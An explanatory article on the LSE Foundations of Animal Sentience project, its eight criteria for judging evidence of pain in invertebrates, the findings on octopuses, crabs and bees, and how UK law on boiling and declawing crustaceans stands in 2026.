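# The Foundations of Animal Sentience team and its research on invertebrate sentience

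## Who are the researchers, and what do they count as evidence of sentience?

Foundations of Animal Sentience, or ASENT, was a research project at the London School of Economics (LSE) that ran from January 2020 to December 2024. The philosopher Jonathan Birch led it. The project studied sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure, and how to recognise it in other animals. Much of its work concerned invertebrates such as octopuses, crabs and bees. It is best known for a list of eight criteria for judging how strong the evidence of sentience is in a given group of animals.

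### The project and its people

The European Research Council, an EU research funder, awarded Birch a Starting Grant of €1.5 million in 2019. According to LSE (2019), researchers then disagreed deeply about what sentience is and what criteria to use for attributing it. CORDIS's *A framework for animal sentience*, the EU research database's account of the finished project, gives three aims: theory, experiment and some effect outside universities. The theoretical part was to describe what sentience involves and how it varies between species. The team chose bees for the experiments. Bees have complex social lives and, as Birch told the European Commission, are much easier to test than octopuses or squid.

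In 2020, the UK government asked Birch to assemble a team to assess the evidence of sentience in cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). The team's report, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), drew on more than 300 scientific studies and introduced the eight criteria. The team's advice led to a change in a bill then before Parliament.

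Birch had earlier written on the evolution of altruism. He set out his view of sentience in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which he regards as the project's most central output. Andrew Crump, a biologist, came to LSE from a doctorate at Queen's University Belfast on how human activity affects animals' cognition and emotions. He was first author on the paper that explains the criteria most fully, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022), written with Heather Browning and other colleagues. He is now Lecturer in Animal Welfare and Cognition at the Royal Veterinary College. Browning, a philosopher who had worked as a zookeeper and animal welfare officer, wrote mainly on how to measure the welfare that animals experience. She left in 2022 for the University of Southampton, where she is Lecturer in Philosophy.

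The 2021 report had two other authors, Alexandra Schnell and Charlotte Burn. Schnell studied learning and memory in cephalopods and crows at Cambridge, and Burn is an animal welfare scientist at the Royal Veterinary College. The bee experiments took place in Lars Chittka's laboratory at Queen Mary University of London. Matilda Gibbons, who had researched chronic pain in mice, led several of them as a doctoral student there.

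ASENT's successor at LSE is the Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience. According to its *People* page, Birch is its first director and it launched in autumn 2025. The Jeremy Coller Foundation supports the centre, whose priority areas include invertebrate sentience and the effects of AI on animals.

### Reflex and pain

Browning and Birch (2022) explain in *Animal sentience* that philosophers use the word "sentience" in two ways. The broad sense covers any subjective experience, including simply seeing or hearing, while the narrow sense covers only experiences that feel good or bad, a quality researchers call valence. The eight criteria focus on negative feelings, especially pain, because animal welfare law is mostly about preventing them. An animal can be sentient without being able to reflect on its feelings or understand anyone else's.

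Pain is easy to confuse with nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Specialised receptors called nociceptors detect these stimuli, and they can do so without the animal feeling anything. When a person touches a hot stove, nociceptors in the skin fire and the hand begins to jerk back before the person feels pain, so the pain cannot have caused the movement. An animal that pulls away from heat has therefore shown a reflex, but an observer still cannot tell whether the heat hurt.

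People have also made the opposite mistake. Into the 1980s, many surgeons believed that babies could not feel pain and rarely gave them anaesthetics, according to LSE's *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (2023). They attributed the babies' screaming and writhing to reflexes. Almost everyone now accepts that babies feel pain, although nobody has proved it. The best available way to assess sentience in any creature that cannot describe its feelings is to collect markers, which are observable features of behaviour or of a nervous system that raise the probability of sentience without proving it.

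### Why brain anatomy is not enough

Comparing brains provides much of the evidence that other mammals are sentient. The part of the human brain most closely linked to experience is the neocortex, a sheet of tissue with six layers. Other mammals have one too, and scientists almost all agree that mammals are sentient. Birds have a structure with similar connections but with clusters of cells instead of layers, and few researchers think that difference matters. Fish have nothing that closely resembles a neocortex, and some scientists doubt their sentience for that reason. The comparison doesn't work for invertebrates, because more than 500 million years of evolution separate them from humans and their brains lack even the basic vertebrate division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain.

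Critics argue that invertebrates do not feel pain because pain requires a neocortex, which invertebrates lack. Birch and colleagues reply that octopuses can see even though their eyes are organised very differently from those of mammals. Different nervous systems might likewise produce pain in different ways.

The philosopher Matthias Michel, who was a member of ASENT for a time, raised a difficulty for that reply using the example of the paramecium. This single-celled organism backs away from acid and discharges tiny defensive threads, which looks a little like a response to pain. Hardly anyone thinks it feels anything, because it has no nervous system. But why should lacking a nervous system count against sentience when lacking a neocortex does not? Browning and Birch concede that no current theory of consciousness can answer this without highly controversial assumptions.

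The researchers combine what is known about an animal's nervous system with tests of behaviour, which they choose by asking what feeling might be useful for. One proposal is that feeling lets an animal compare different things, such as a burn and a meal, on a common scale and decide which matters more. Another is that it helps an animal learn by marking things as good or bad. Learning or making trade-offs is not enough alone to show that an animal feels. Crump and colleagues cite experiments in which rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain showed simple forms of both. The behaviour therefore has to be complex enough that a mechanism without feeling is unlikely to explain it.

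### From seven criteria to eight

The team started from a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had produced and that Smith and Boyd published in 1991. It had seven items:

- receptors for harmful stimuli, with nerves leading to the lower parts of the central nervous system
- "higher" brain centres, especially something like the human cerebral cortex
- pathways between the two
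- receptors for opioids in the central nervous system
- responses that painkillers alter
- responses that work like human ones in avoiding or limiting damage
- lasting responses, with reluctance to undergo the procedure again and an ability to learn what precedes it

A European scientific panel applied the list in 2005, in a report that shaped the EU's 2010 directive on animals in research.

The earlier list was written with vertebrates in mind, and Birch and colleagues found it too narrow in some places and too lenient in others. Opioids reduce pain in mammals, but an invertebrate might use other chemicals to do the same, so Birch's team accepts any that have the right effect. They also look for brain regions that integrate information, rather than for "higher" centres. The old behavioural criteria were too easy to meet. Pulling a hand off a hot stove limits damage, for example, but it is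 a reflex. Reluctance to repeat a procedure may only be sensitisation, a heightened response to a stimulus the animal has met before. Sensitisation occurs even in jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system.

The eight criteria, with the reason for each, are as follows.

1. The animal has nociceptors. It could have them and feel nothing, so they add only a little to the case, much as having eyes makes conscious vision somewhat more likely.
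2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses. Scientists dispute which regions matter for experience in humans and other mammals, but they widely agree that experience depends on regions of this sort.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions. Without them, a harmful stimulus could trigger a local reflex and go no further.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs, antidepressants or the animal's own neurotransmitters change its response to harm, in the way one would expect if they eased pain or distress. A drug that simply makes the animal sluggish does not count. One that only numbs the nociceptors is weaker evidence than one that acts in the brain.
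5. The animal makes motivational trade-offs: it weighs harm against reward, so that it may accept a harmful stimulus for a large reward and avoid the same stimulus for a small one. This suggests that it can value both on a single scale.
6. It protects an injury flexibly, for instance by guarding, grooming or rubbing the damaged spot. This suggests that its brain represents where the harm is, particularly if the animal tries something else when its first response fails.
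7. It learns to associate a neutral stimulus with a harmful one, or learns new ways to avoid harm. Feeling could assist such learning by giving neutral things a good or bad label. Sensitisation does not count, and neither does habituation, in which an animal stops responding to something familiar.
8. When injured, it treats a painkiller or anaesthetic as valuable. It may learn to dose itself, come to prefer the place where the drug is available, or put the drug ahead of food. What people want from a painkiller is relief from the unpleasantness of pain, and the team considers this criterion compelling in its own right.

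Learning is the most contested of the behavioural criteria, because humans appear to form simple associations unconsciously. Crump and colleagues see a closer link to sentience in harder tasks, such as relearning a rule after the experimenter reverses it, or connecting two events separated in time. They still accept evidence of any associative learning, but give some examples more weight than others. They exclude physiological stress because stress and pain can each occur without the other.

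As a check, the team applied the list to animals whose status few people dispute. Laboratory rats would satisfy all eight criteria, and jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly satisfy any. This offers some reassurance, but the check assumes that animals without a central nervous system do not feel, which is the kind of assumption that Michel's paramecium example gives reason to doubt.

### Confidence levels and grades

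The team gives each criterion a confidence level that reflects both the amount and the quality of the evidence. "Very high" means there is no room for reasonable doubt. "High" means the reviewers are convinced but some doubt remains, and "medium" means they have concerns about the reliability of the studies. "Low" means there is little evidence either way, "very low" means the evidence is seriously inadequate, and "no confidence" means there is no evidence.

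A low rating means that there is little evidence that an animal meets the criteria, not that research has shown it doesn't. Penaeid shrimps, which are farmed commercially, rate poorly on most criteria, but scientists have barely studied them.

The overall grade depends on how many criteria an animal satisfies with high or very high confidence.

| Criteria satisfied | Evidence of sentience | What the team advises |
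|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | Very strong | Protect the animals; no urgent need for more research on the question |
| 5 or 6 | Strong | Treat them as sentient in welfare law |
| 3 or 4 | Substantial | Do more research; protection may still be reasonable, for example if close relatives have stronger evidence |
| 2 | Some | Do not rule sentience out |
| 0 or 1 | Unknown or unlikely | Conclude "unlikely" only if good studies show that the other markers are absent |

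The grades apply to broad groups of related species. There are about 15,000 species of decapod, and grading each one separately would give nearly all of them the lowest grade because they have been studied so little. Scientists also generalize across mammals, since much of the evidence for mammalian sentience comes from the laboratory rat.

Birch and colleagues call the scheme a rule of thumb. They decided against numerical weights because they thought these would be arbitrary, but a plain count weights all the criteria equally, so having nociceptors matters as much as seeking out a painkiller. The criteria are also not independent. An animal that satisfies criterion 3 must also satisfy 1 and 2, so anatomy alone can be enough for the grade "substantial". Nicola Clayton, the Cambridge psychologist who wrote the report's foreword, wondered whether criteria 4 and 8 tend to go together, since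 both concern painkillers. Which criteria an animal meets is therefore more informative than how many, and Birch and colleagues ask readers to look at the whole pattern of evidence.

### The marker method in 2025

Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025) describe the approach in more general terms in *Evaluating animal consciousness*, published in the journal *Science*. Kristin Andrews is a philosopher at York University in Toronto, and Jeff Sebo is a philosopher at New York University. According to York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness*, researchers pick one dimension of consciousness, such as feeling pain or seeing an object, identify behaviour and anatomy that go with it in humans, and then look for the same features in another species. Andrews, Birch and Sebo also call for more work on feelings other than pain, such as joy, and for methods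 that do not injure the animals.

It also makes clear that a marker's value depends on context. Speech is good evidence of certain conscious thoughts and emotions in humans. But large language models also converse fluently, and the three philosophers do not accept language alone as strong evidence of consciousness in anything nonhuman.

The method does not rely on any one theory of consciousness, of which Andrews and colleagues count 22. *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* objects to this caution, arguing that a lack of consensus does not show any particular theory to be false, and that each should be assessed on its merits. That is fair, but a government deciding whether to protect crabs cannot wait for philosophers to finish assessing the theories, and a list of markers at least lets people who favour different theories look at the same evidence.

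## What have they found in crabs, octopuses and bees, and does it show that these animals feel?

The team first applied its criteria to decapods and cephalopods. Birch and colleagues rated ten groups of animals, and the table lists the criteria that each group met with high or very high confidence.

| Group | Criteria met | Count | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 7 | Very strong |
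| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| Nautiluses | 1 | 1 | Unknown |

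Clayton's foreword also credits caridean shrimps with substantial evidence, but two criteria are not enough for that grade.

Much of the ranking reflects how much researchers have studied each group. They have given sustained attention to octopuses and true crabs, less to squid, cuttlefish and hermit crabs, and hardly any to nautiluses and penaeid shrimps. The team never had high confidence that any group failed a criterion. It had picked decapods and cephalopods because they seemed plausible candidates for sentience, so the lack of clear failures is less surprising than it seems.

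In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to 2024 and reached the same counts as before: octopuses met seven criteria, cuttlefish and squid four, and nautiluses one. Octopuses are the only animals in the table with a high rating for valuing a painkiller when injured. The review also describes an experiment in which severed octopus arms pulled away from pinches, acid and fresh water, but not from seawater or a gentle touch. An arm can evidently distinguish harmful stimuli from harmless ones without a brain, so withdrawal adds little to the case for sentience.

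### The evidence on true crabs

True crabs have exactly the five criteria that "strong" requires, so a single lower rating would change their grade.

The first criterion is nociceptors. When Crump and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022, nobody had conclusively identified a nociceptor in any decapod by recording from it. Puri and Faulkes had recorded from nerves in crayfish antennae, which responded to water at 60 °C but not consistently to strong acid or alkali. They did not try milder temperatures, so the cells might only detect warmth. The team based its high rating on indirect evidence. Crabs and lobsters produce proteins that, in other animals, detect harmful stimuli, and insects, their close relatives, have nociceptors. Comstock (2022) thought the rating too high for penaeid shrimps, given Puri and Faulkes's negative results with acid and alkali. Lowering it would leave those shrimps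 meeting no criteria. In *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean*, Kasiouras, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) have since recorded from the central nervous system of shore crabs while applying mechanical stimuli and acetic acid to the body, the kind of direct evidence the team lacked.

The evidence on integrative brain regions is firmer. Crabs have structures called hemiellipsoid bodies, which resemble the regions that insects use for learning and memory. Strausfeld and colleagues compared 19 decapods and found that true crabs had the largest hemiellipsoid bodies for their brain size. In a separate experiment, crabs gradually stopped fleeing from a repeated visual threat. When the experimenters changed the background, the crabs fled again and activity in their hemiellipsoid bodies returned. But nobody had traced a pathway from nociceptors to these regions, so criterion 3 stayed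 at low confidence.

The team has very high confidence that drugs change true crabs' responses to harm, which seems more than the evidence supports. In one species, morphine weakened the defensive response to electric shock, and a drug that blocks opioids cancelled the effect. In another experiment, however, shore crabs on morphine went limp, so the drug may only have made them sluggish. *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas* (2024) adds to the doubt by reporting that morphine did not alter the crabs' responses to an injection of acid.

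The evidence from drugs for anxiety and depression is better. The antidepressant fluoxetine removed striped shore crabs' preference for the dark. Fossat and colleagues found that crayfish avoided the lit arms of a maze after electric shocks and explored them again after receiving an anti-anxiety drug. But crayfish are not true crabs. If the team lowered this one rating to medium, the evidence for true crabs would drop from "strong" to "substantial".

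Crump and colleagues rely on five studies as evidence of flexible self-protection, none of which they find fully convincing alone. In one, crabs touched the wound more often if an experimenter had pulled off their claw than if they had shed it themselves. In another, crabs that had formalin injected into one claw rubbed that claw with the other.

Shore crabs also learn to avoid shocks. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) describes an experiment with two dark shelters, one of which gave shocks. Crabs at first returned to whichever shelter they had chosen before, but those that had received shocks soon became more likely to switch. When a barrier let them reach only one shelter at a time, they did not tell the two apart.

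### Hermit crabs and the trade-off test

Robert Elwood, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, and his colleague Appel designed the experiments that became the model for testing motivational trade-offs. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. Elwood and Appel gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells, raising the voltage until they left. If leaving were a simple reflex, a crab should leave at the same voltage whatever shell it was in. On average, the crabs left a preferred shell at 17.7 volts and a less preferred one at 15.0, as if they were weighing the shock against the value of the shell.

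The statistics are weak. Elwood and Appel reported P = 0.0465, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, but used a one-tailed test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. Crump and colleagues calculate that a two-tailed test would have given 0.093. In a second experiment, with shocks fixed at 8 volts, crabs were also less likely to abandon the preferred shells. But the two kinds of shell differ in shape, which might affect how well they conduct the shock.

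Magee and Elwood avoided that problem by changing the smell of the water. Only 41% of crabs left their shells when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80% with another smell and 95% with none. But the crabs that left did so at similar voltages in all three conditions, and a very strong smell of mussels, a possible food, kept crabs in their shells as well as the predator's smell did. Crump and colleagues therefore have only medium confidence that hermit crabs make trade-offs.

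Elwood draws a firmer conclusion from the same experiments, arguing that the crabs' decisions cannot be reflexes. He also points out that a day after receiving shocks, hermit crabs were still more willing to move into a new shell than crabs that had not been shocked. In *Animal sentience research*, their 2022 reply to commentaries on the decapod paper, Crump, Browning and colleagues accept that delayed changes in behaviour can sometimes be evidence of pain. They declined to make them a criterion because almost any behaviour, including sleeping and fighting, can occur after a harmful stimulus has ended.

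True crabs had a low rating for trade-offs in 2021, and a later study partly fills that gap. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, let 60 shore crabs choose between a lit area and a dark shelter over 20 trials. Some received a shock of 6 or 12 volts on entering the shelter. Crabs used the shelter less when the shock was stronger and more when the light outside was brighter. However, crabs in dim light came to avoid the shelter even without shocks, perhaps because the experimenters kept lifting them out of it. The evidence is promising, but with ten crabs in each group it is probably not enough for a high rating.

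### Flies, cockroaches and bees

In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues applied the criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six criteria, as did adult cockroaches and termites. Adults of three other orders, including bees, wasps and ants (Hymenoptera), met three or four, and adult beetles met fewer. The reviewers found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but there were large gaps in the evidence, especially for young insects.

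Flies therefore score higher than crabs, perhaps partly because fruit flies are standard laboratory animals and have been studied more.

Two experiments at Queen Mary tested bumblebees for trade-offs and self-protection, and only the second was published after the insect review. In the first, *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022), 41 bees foraged one at a time among four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, marked with a different colour, held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee's group. After an unheated stage, the experimenters heated the first pair to 55 °C.

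When all four feeders held equally strong sugar, heating two of them cut that pair's share of feeding visits from 0.5 to 0.3, so the bees avoided the heat. They fed at the hot feeders more often when the other two held weaker sugar. The evidence for a trade-off is that, as the sugar in the other two feeders rose, visits to the heatable pair, which held 40% sugar, fell more steeply when that pair was hot than when it was cool (interaction P = 0.039).

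The hermit crabs were reacting to a harmful stimulus already under way, whereas the bees seem to have learned to choose feeders by colour, which depends on memory and so on the brain. The evidence for this learning is that the number of times they landed on a feeder without drinking fell by more than half between their first foraging trip and their last. However, the result is only modestly significant, and the heated stage always came second. By then the bees had had more practice, which might have strengthened their preference for strong sugar, although practice would not explain why they avoided heat when the sugar was equal.

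In the second experiment, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, tested an old claim that insects ignore their injuries. They used 82 bees. They touched some on one antenna with a probe at 65 °C, touched others with an unheated probe and left the rest alone. In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot probe groomed the touched antenna for an average of 6.65 seconds and the other antenna for 0.75 seconds. After an unheated touch, the averages were 1.19 and 0.55 seconds, which did not differ significantly.

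Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other one whether or not the probe was hot, so the effect specific to heat was brief. Gibbons and her co-authors suggest that the nociceptive signal may have faded after about two minutes. Mice injected with formalin also have a short first burst of grooming.

Adult Hymenoptera already met four criteria: nociceptors, integrative brain regions, trade-offs and learning. Self-protection was the fifth, and it raised the evidence from "substantial" to "strong". That change is open to question because Crump and colleagues had asked for more than a reflex, such as a range of responses that an animal changes if they do not work. The bees showed one response for two minutes. The experiment does refute the claim that insects never attend to an injured body part.

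An earlier experiment on honeybees found no evidence that they feel pain. Groening, Venini and Srinivasan (2017), in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, put a tight clip on one leg of some bees and amputated the end of a leg in others. They then offered these bees and uninjured ones a choice of plain sugar solution or sugar solution with morphine. Injured and uninjured bees both took about 30% of their drink from the morphine feeder. The bees with amputations drank more morphine, but they drank more altogether, probably because healing takes energy.

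That experiment directly tested criterion 8, and the bees did not pass. The result is inconclusive, because morphine's bitter taste may have put them off and the clips may not have pinched hard enough to hurt. Still, it should count as some evidence that bees don't meet the criterion. The team's scheme includes ratings for confidence that a group fails a criterion, but the team has never given one.

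The newest evidence comes from ants. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) amputated or burned the end of one leg and later put the ants on a plate that slowly warmed up. Four days after surgery, ants with amputations sped up at 36 °C and uninjured ants at 38 °C. Results for burned ants were mixed. They sped up only at 40 °C, but began to spend more time moving at a lower temperature than uninjured ants did. Lasting sensitivity after an injury is a feature of chronic pain in people, but it is also a form of sensitisation, which the criteria exclude.

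Other researchers are looking beyond pain. Mendl's *Shared feelings?* (2026) discusses evidence that emotional states can pass from one bumblebee to another, and *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) cites the finding that male fruit flies seek out alcohol when deprived of mating. The eight criteria concern pain, so findings like these don't count towards them.

### Could an animal meet the criteria and feel nothing?

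The biologist Marian Dawkins objected that people do many complex things unconsciously, so animals might do everything on the list unconsciously too. In their reply to the commentaries, Crump and colleagues said they knew of no evidence that humans can unconsciously weigh injury against reward, tend a wound flexibly or value a painkiller in sophisticated ways. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on a lack of evidence, and few researchers have tested whether people can tend wounds without awareness.

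In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) offer a more demanding test. They argue that a response is not a good indicator of sentience if it also occurs in subjects that most scientists assume feel nothing at the time. They collected responses from plants, single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. They wrote about fish, but their method works for any animal. Some of the responses they collected match several of the team's markers.

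| Marker | What Mason and Lavery's cases show |
|---|---|
| Drugs change the response to harm | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in rats with severed spinal cords; a local anaesthetic dampens leaf closing in mimosa plants |
| Trade-offs | Decerebrate rats take more sugar when hungry, but this does not pit harm against reward |
| Self-protection | Decerebrate rats turn to an injury and lick or bite it, but stop as soon as the stimulus ends |
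| Learning | Decerebrate cats learn which of two tones predicts a shock, and relearn when the experimenter swaps them |
| Valuing a painkiller when injured | No direct match, although former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine too small to feel |

Decerebrate mammals show some version of the crabs' three strongest markers beyond anatomy, which are drug effects, self-protection and learning. This weakens the case that crabs feel. The cases for octopuses and bees are less affected. None of Mason and Lavery's subjects sought pain relief for an injury, as octopuses do, or used remembered colours to weigh heat against food, as bumblebees do. The bumblebees also kept grooming after the probe was removed.

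The test assumes that mammals need a cerebrum to feel, which some researchers doubt. And a response that can occur without feeling may still be more common in animals that feel. Mason and Lavery themselves treat fish as sentient, as a precaution. They expect better evidence from tasks that require working memory or teach an animal an entirely new action.

Brian Key and Deborah Brown, and separately Patrick Butlin, raised a different objection, that the criteria are linked to sentience only in humans and other animals might do the same things without feeling anything. Crump and colleagues answered that this becomes less likely as lines of evidence accumulate. How much less likely depends on whether those lines are independent. Suppose each of five markers is twice as likely in a sentient animal as in one that feels nothing. If the markers are independent, finding all five multiplies the odds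 of sentience by 32. If all five follow from having a capable brain, finding them all may raise the odds little more than finding one. The team accepts that its criteria overlap but cannot say by how much.

Simon Brown questioned the team's suggestion that trade-offs show pain and reward being weighed on a common scale of value. He proposed instead that pain blocks attention to other needs, and that more intense pain blocks more of it. Crump and colleagues replied that the hermit crab results fit either explanation, and that both involve central processing rather than a reflex. The bumblebee experiment may help decide between them, because the bees chose a feeder by its colour before they reached the heat, so pain could not have been blocking their interest in sugar when they chose.

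Several commentators, including Gibbons and Chittka, thought criterion 7, on learning, was too easy to meet because it accepted the simplest kind of conditioning, in which a signal and a harmful stimulus overlap in time. Crump and colleagues accepted the criticism and proposed to exclude that kind, which they said would not materially alter their assessment of decapods. Schnell and colleagues used the narrower version for cephalopods, and the counts stayed the same.

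The hardest case is the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with fewer than 400 neurons. Elizabeth Irvine argued that it meets three criteria, which would give it "substantial" evidence of sentience. She thought this implausible because the worm fails other criteria. Crump and colleagues replied that this is the kind of reason that justifies departing from the usual grade. In their own paper, they give another reason for caution, which is that a single type of neuron appears to make nematodes tolerate more danger when hungry.

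Kristin Andrews drew the opposite conclusion, taking the same worm's success on some criteria as a sign that it may be sentient. She proposed that scientists adopt "all animals are sentient" as a working hypothesis. Crump and colleagues welcomed this as encouragement to study neglected animals, but refused to assume that all animals are sentient, which they said would not be open-minded. The markers cannot settle whether Irvine or Andrews is right, because the two disagree about how likely such a simple animal was to feel anything before the markers were considered.

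## When is the evidence enough to protect an animal, and how can its welfare be measured?

People might boil crabs alive in the mistaken belief that they feel nothing, or pay for stunning equipment when crabs can't suffer. Precaution means accepting more of the second mistake to make fewer of the first, and it doesn't require believing that crabs probably feel pain. In the team's scheme, "strong evidence" means evidence good enough to justify some protection. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) stress in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that "strong evidence" doesn't imply any particular probability of sentience, or even that the probability is above 50%. How much protection is justified depends on the cost, since a cheap measure needs less evidence than an expensive one.

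### What the 2021 review recommended

The Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against animal cruelty in England and Wales, covers only vertebrates. Ministers can extend it to other animals if scientific evidence satisfies them that those animals can experience pain or suffering. Birch and colleagues advised the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) that the evidence meets this standard for all cephalopods and decapods, and that any new law on sentience should include them.

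That advice went further than the five-of-eight threshold, which only octopuses and true crabs had reached. Birch and colleagues argued that the law could generalise across cephalopods and decapods as it already does across vertebrates. The reasoning is consistent, but it makes the case for protecting shrimp depend mostly on their kinship with crabs, which is not one of the eight criteria.

The review also made recommendations about particular practices, including declawing, in which fishers remove one or both of a crab's claws and return the animal to the sea. Birch and colleagues had high confidence that this causes suffering. Crump, Browning and colleagues, in *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, cite evidence that declawed crabs tend and shield the wound, struggle to feed and fight, and can die within days. The UK banned declawing in 1986, but an EU regulation overrode the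 ban in 2000. The team recommended restoring the ban.

Another was boiling alive, which routinely takes more than two minutes to kill large crustaceans. Destroying only the brain may not be a humane alternative, because a lobster has 13 clusters of nerve cells along its body and researchers don't know which of them might produce feeling. The team therefore recommended slicing lobsters lengthwise, spiking crabs through both of their main nerve clusters, or using a specialist electrical device. They wanted a ban on boiling wherever a more humane method is available, unless the animal is effectively stunned first. But they supported stunning cautiously, because it reduces the nervous system's response to boiling water without abolishing it.

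Birch and colleagues concluded that high-welfare octopus farming is impossible. Octopuses are solitary and often attack one another in confined spaces. Farmers would also have to provide hiding places, stable water conditions and, usually, live prey. No commercial slaughter method is humane, and the one method that researchers recommend, an overdose of anaesthetic, is unsuitable for animals that people will eat. The team suggested that the government consider banning imports. Nobody farmed octopuses in the UK, so a domestic ban would have had no immediate effect on welfare.

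### What the 2022 Act does

Defra published the review on 19 November 2021. In an amendment paper of the same date, the House of Lords' *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* (2021), Lord Benyon proposed adding cephalopods and decapods to the bill, which until then had covered only vertebrates. The bill became law on 28 April 2022.

The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which can examine any UK government policy and report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the harm it might do to animals' welfare. The government then has three months, not counting parliamentary breaks, to respond in Parliament. Ministers can extend the Act to other invertebrates, such as insects, if both Houses approve.

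The Act does not make it an offence to harm a crab. Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) state that welfare need not take precedence over other considerations, and that the Act does not apply to policies of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish governments. The Act's requirement is modest, as a recent case shows. ShootingUK's *Sentience committee backs deer culling policy* (2026) reports that the committee found Defra had paid due regard to welfare in its policies on deer and grey squirrels, though it wanted a review of shooters' competence.

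### Where UK rules stand in 2026

Other laws govern how people may treat animals, and most predate the review. The table draws on the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*, which the government updated in April 2026.

| Law | Cephalopods | Decapods |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022: scrutiny of government policy | Covered | Covered |
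| Animal Welfare Act 2006: cruelty and duty of care | Not covered | Not covered |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986: licensing of experiments | Covered | Not covered |
| Welfare of Farmed Animals Regulations 2007 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing Regulations 2015 | General duty only | General duty only |

The Animal Sentience Committee wants all these laws to adopt the 2022 definition of an animal. But it told MPs in February that this was an opinion, not a formal report, so the government does not have to respond (Animal Sentience Committee, 2026). In *Animal Experiments*, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) promised only a "phased approach" to protecting decapods in experiments.

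The killing regulations matter most for boiling. Under them, anyone who kills an animal must not cause it avoidable pain, distress or suffering, and must have the knowledge and skill to do the job humanely. These requirements have covered invertebrates since before the 2022 Act. The Animal Law Foundation, a campaign group, argues that boiling alive is already illegal because the law now recognises that lobsters are sentient and quicker methods exist, which makes the suffering avoidable. In its February letter, the Animal Sentience Committee said that the regulations did not include cephalopods and decapods, although a table in the same letter listed invertebrates among the animals covered. The Committee corrected the mistake in the April version but noted that nobody has issued guidance on what counts as avoidable suffering.

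In December 2025 the government published an animal welfare strategy for England that promised such guidance, including a statement that live boiling is unacceptable. Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025) reported this as a ban, but guidance only explains how the government interprets an existing law. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) says that local authorities and inspectors are responsible for enforcement. On 31 March 2026 the Defra minister Eagle still said, in *Cephalopods and Shellfish* (2026), that the government would publish the guidance. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), the foundation cited the guidance as a commitment in July when it asked Welsh ministers to do the same.

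In *Crustacean Welfare* (2026), the Shellfish Association of Great Britain expects the guidance to rule out chilling and freezing conscious animals as well as boiling them. The association says that all the major UK processors already use electrical stunning, so the burden would fall mainly on fishmongers and restaurants. It also expects the guidance to cover only larger crustaceans killed on land, and not prawns or shrimps. Prawns and shrimps are most of the world's farmed decapods by number, and Crump and colleagues cite an estimate of 210 to 530 billion of them in 2017.

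Birch and colleagues recommended ending sales of live decapods to untrained buyers, who may store and kill them badly, but the government has rejected the idea. In *Shellfish*, Eagle (2025) replied to a similar proposal that there were no plans to ban live sales to the public. Many companies have stopped such sales anyway. Pressat's *UK retailers race ahead of live boiling ban to protect crustacean welfare* (2026) reports figures from the campaign group Crustacean Compassion showing that 19 of 30 seafood suppliers and supermarkets had published policies against selling live crustaceans for home cooking.

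### Is five out of eight enough?

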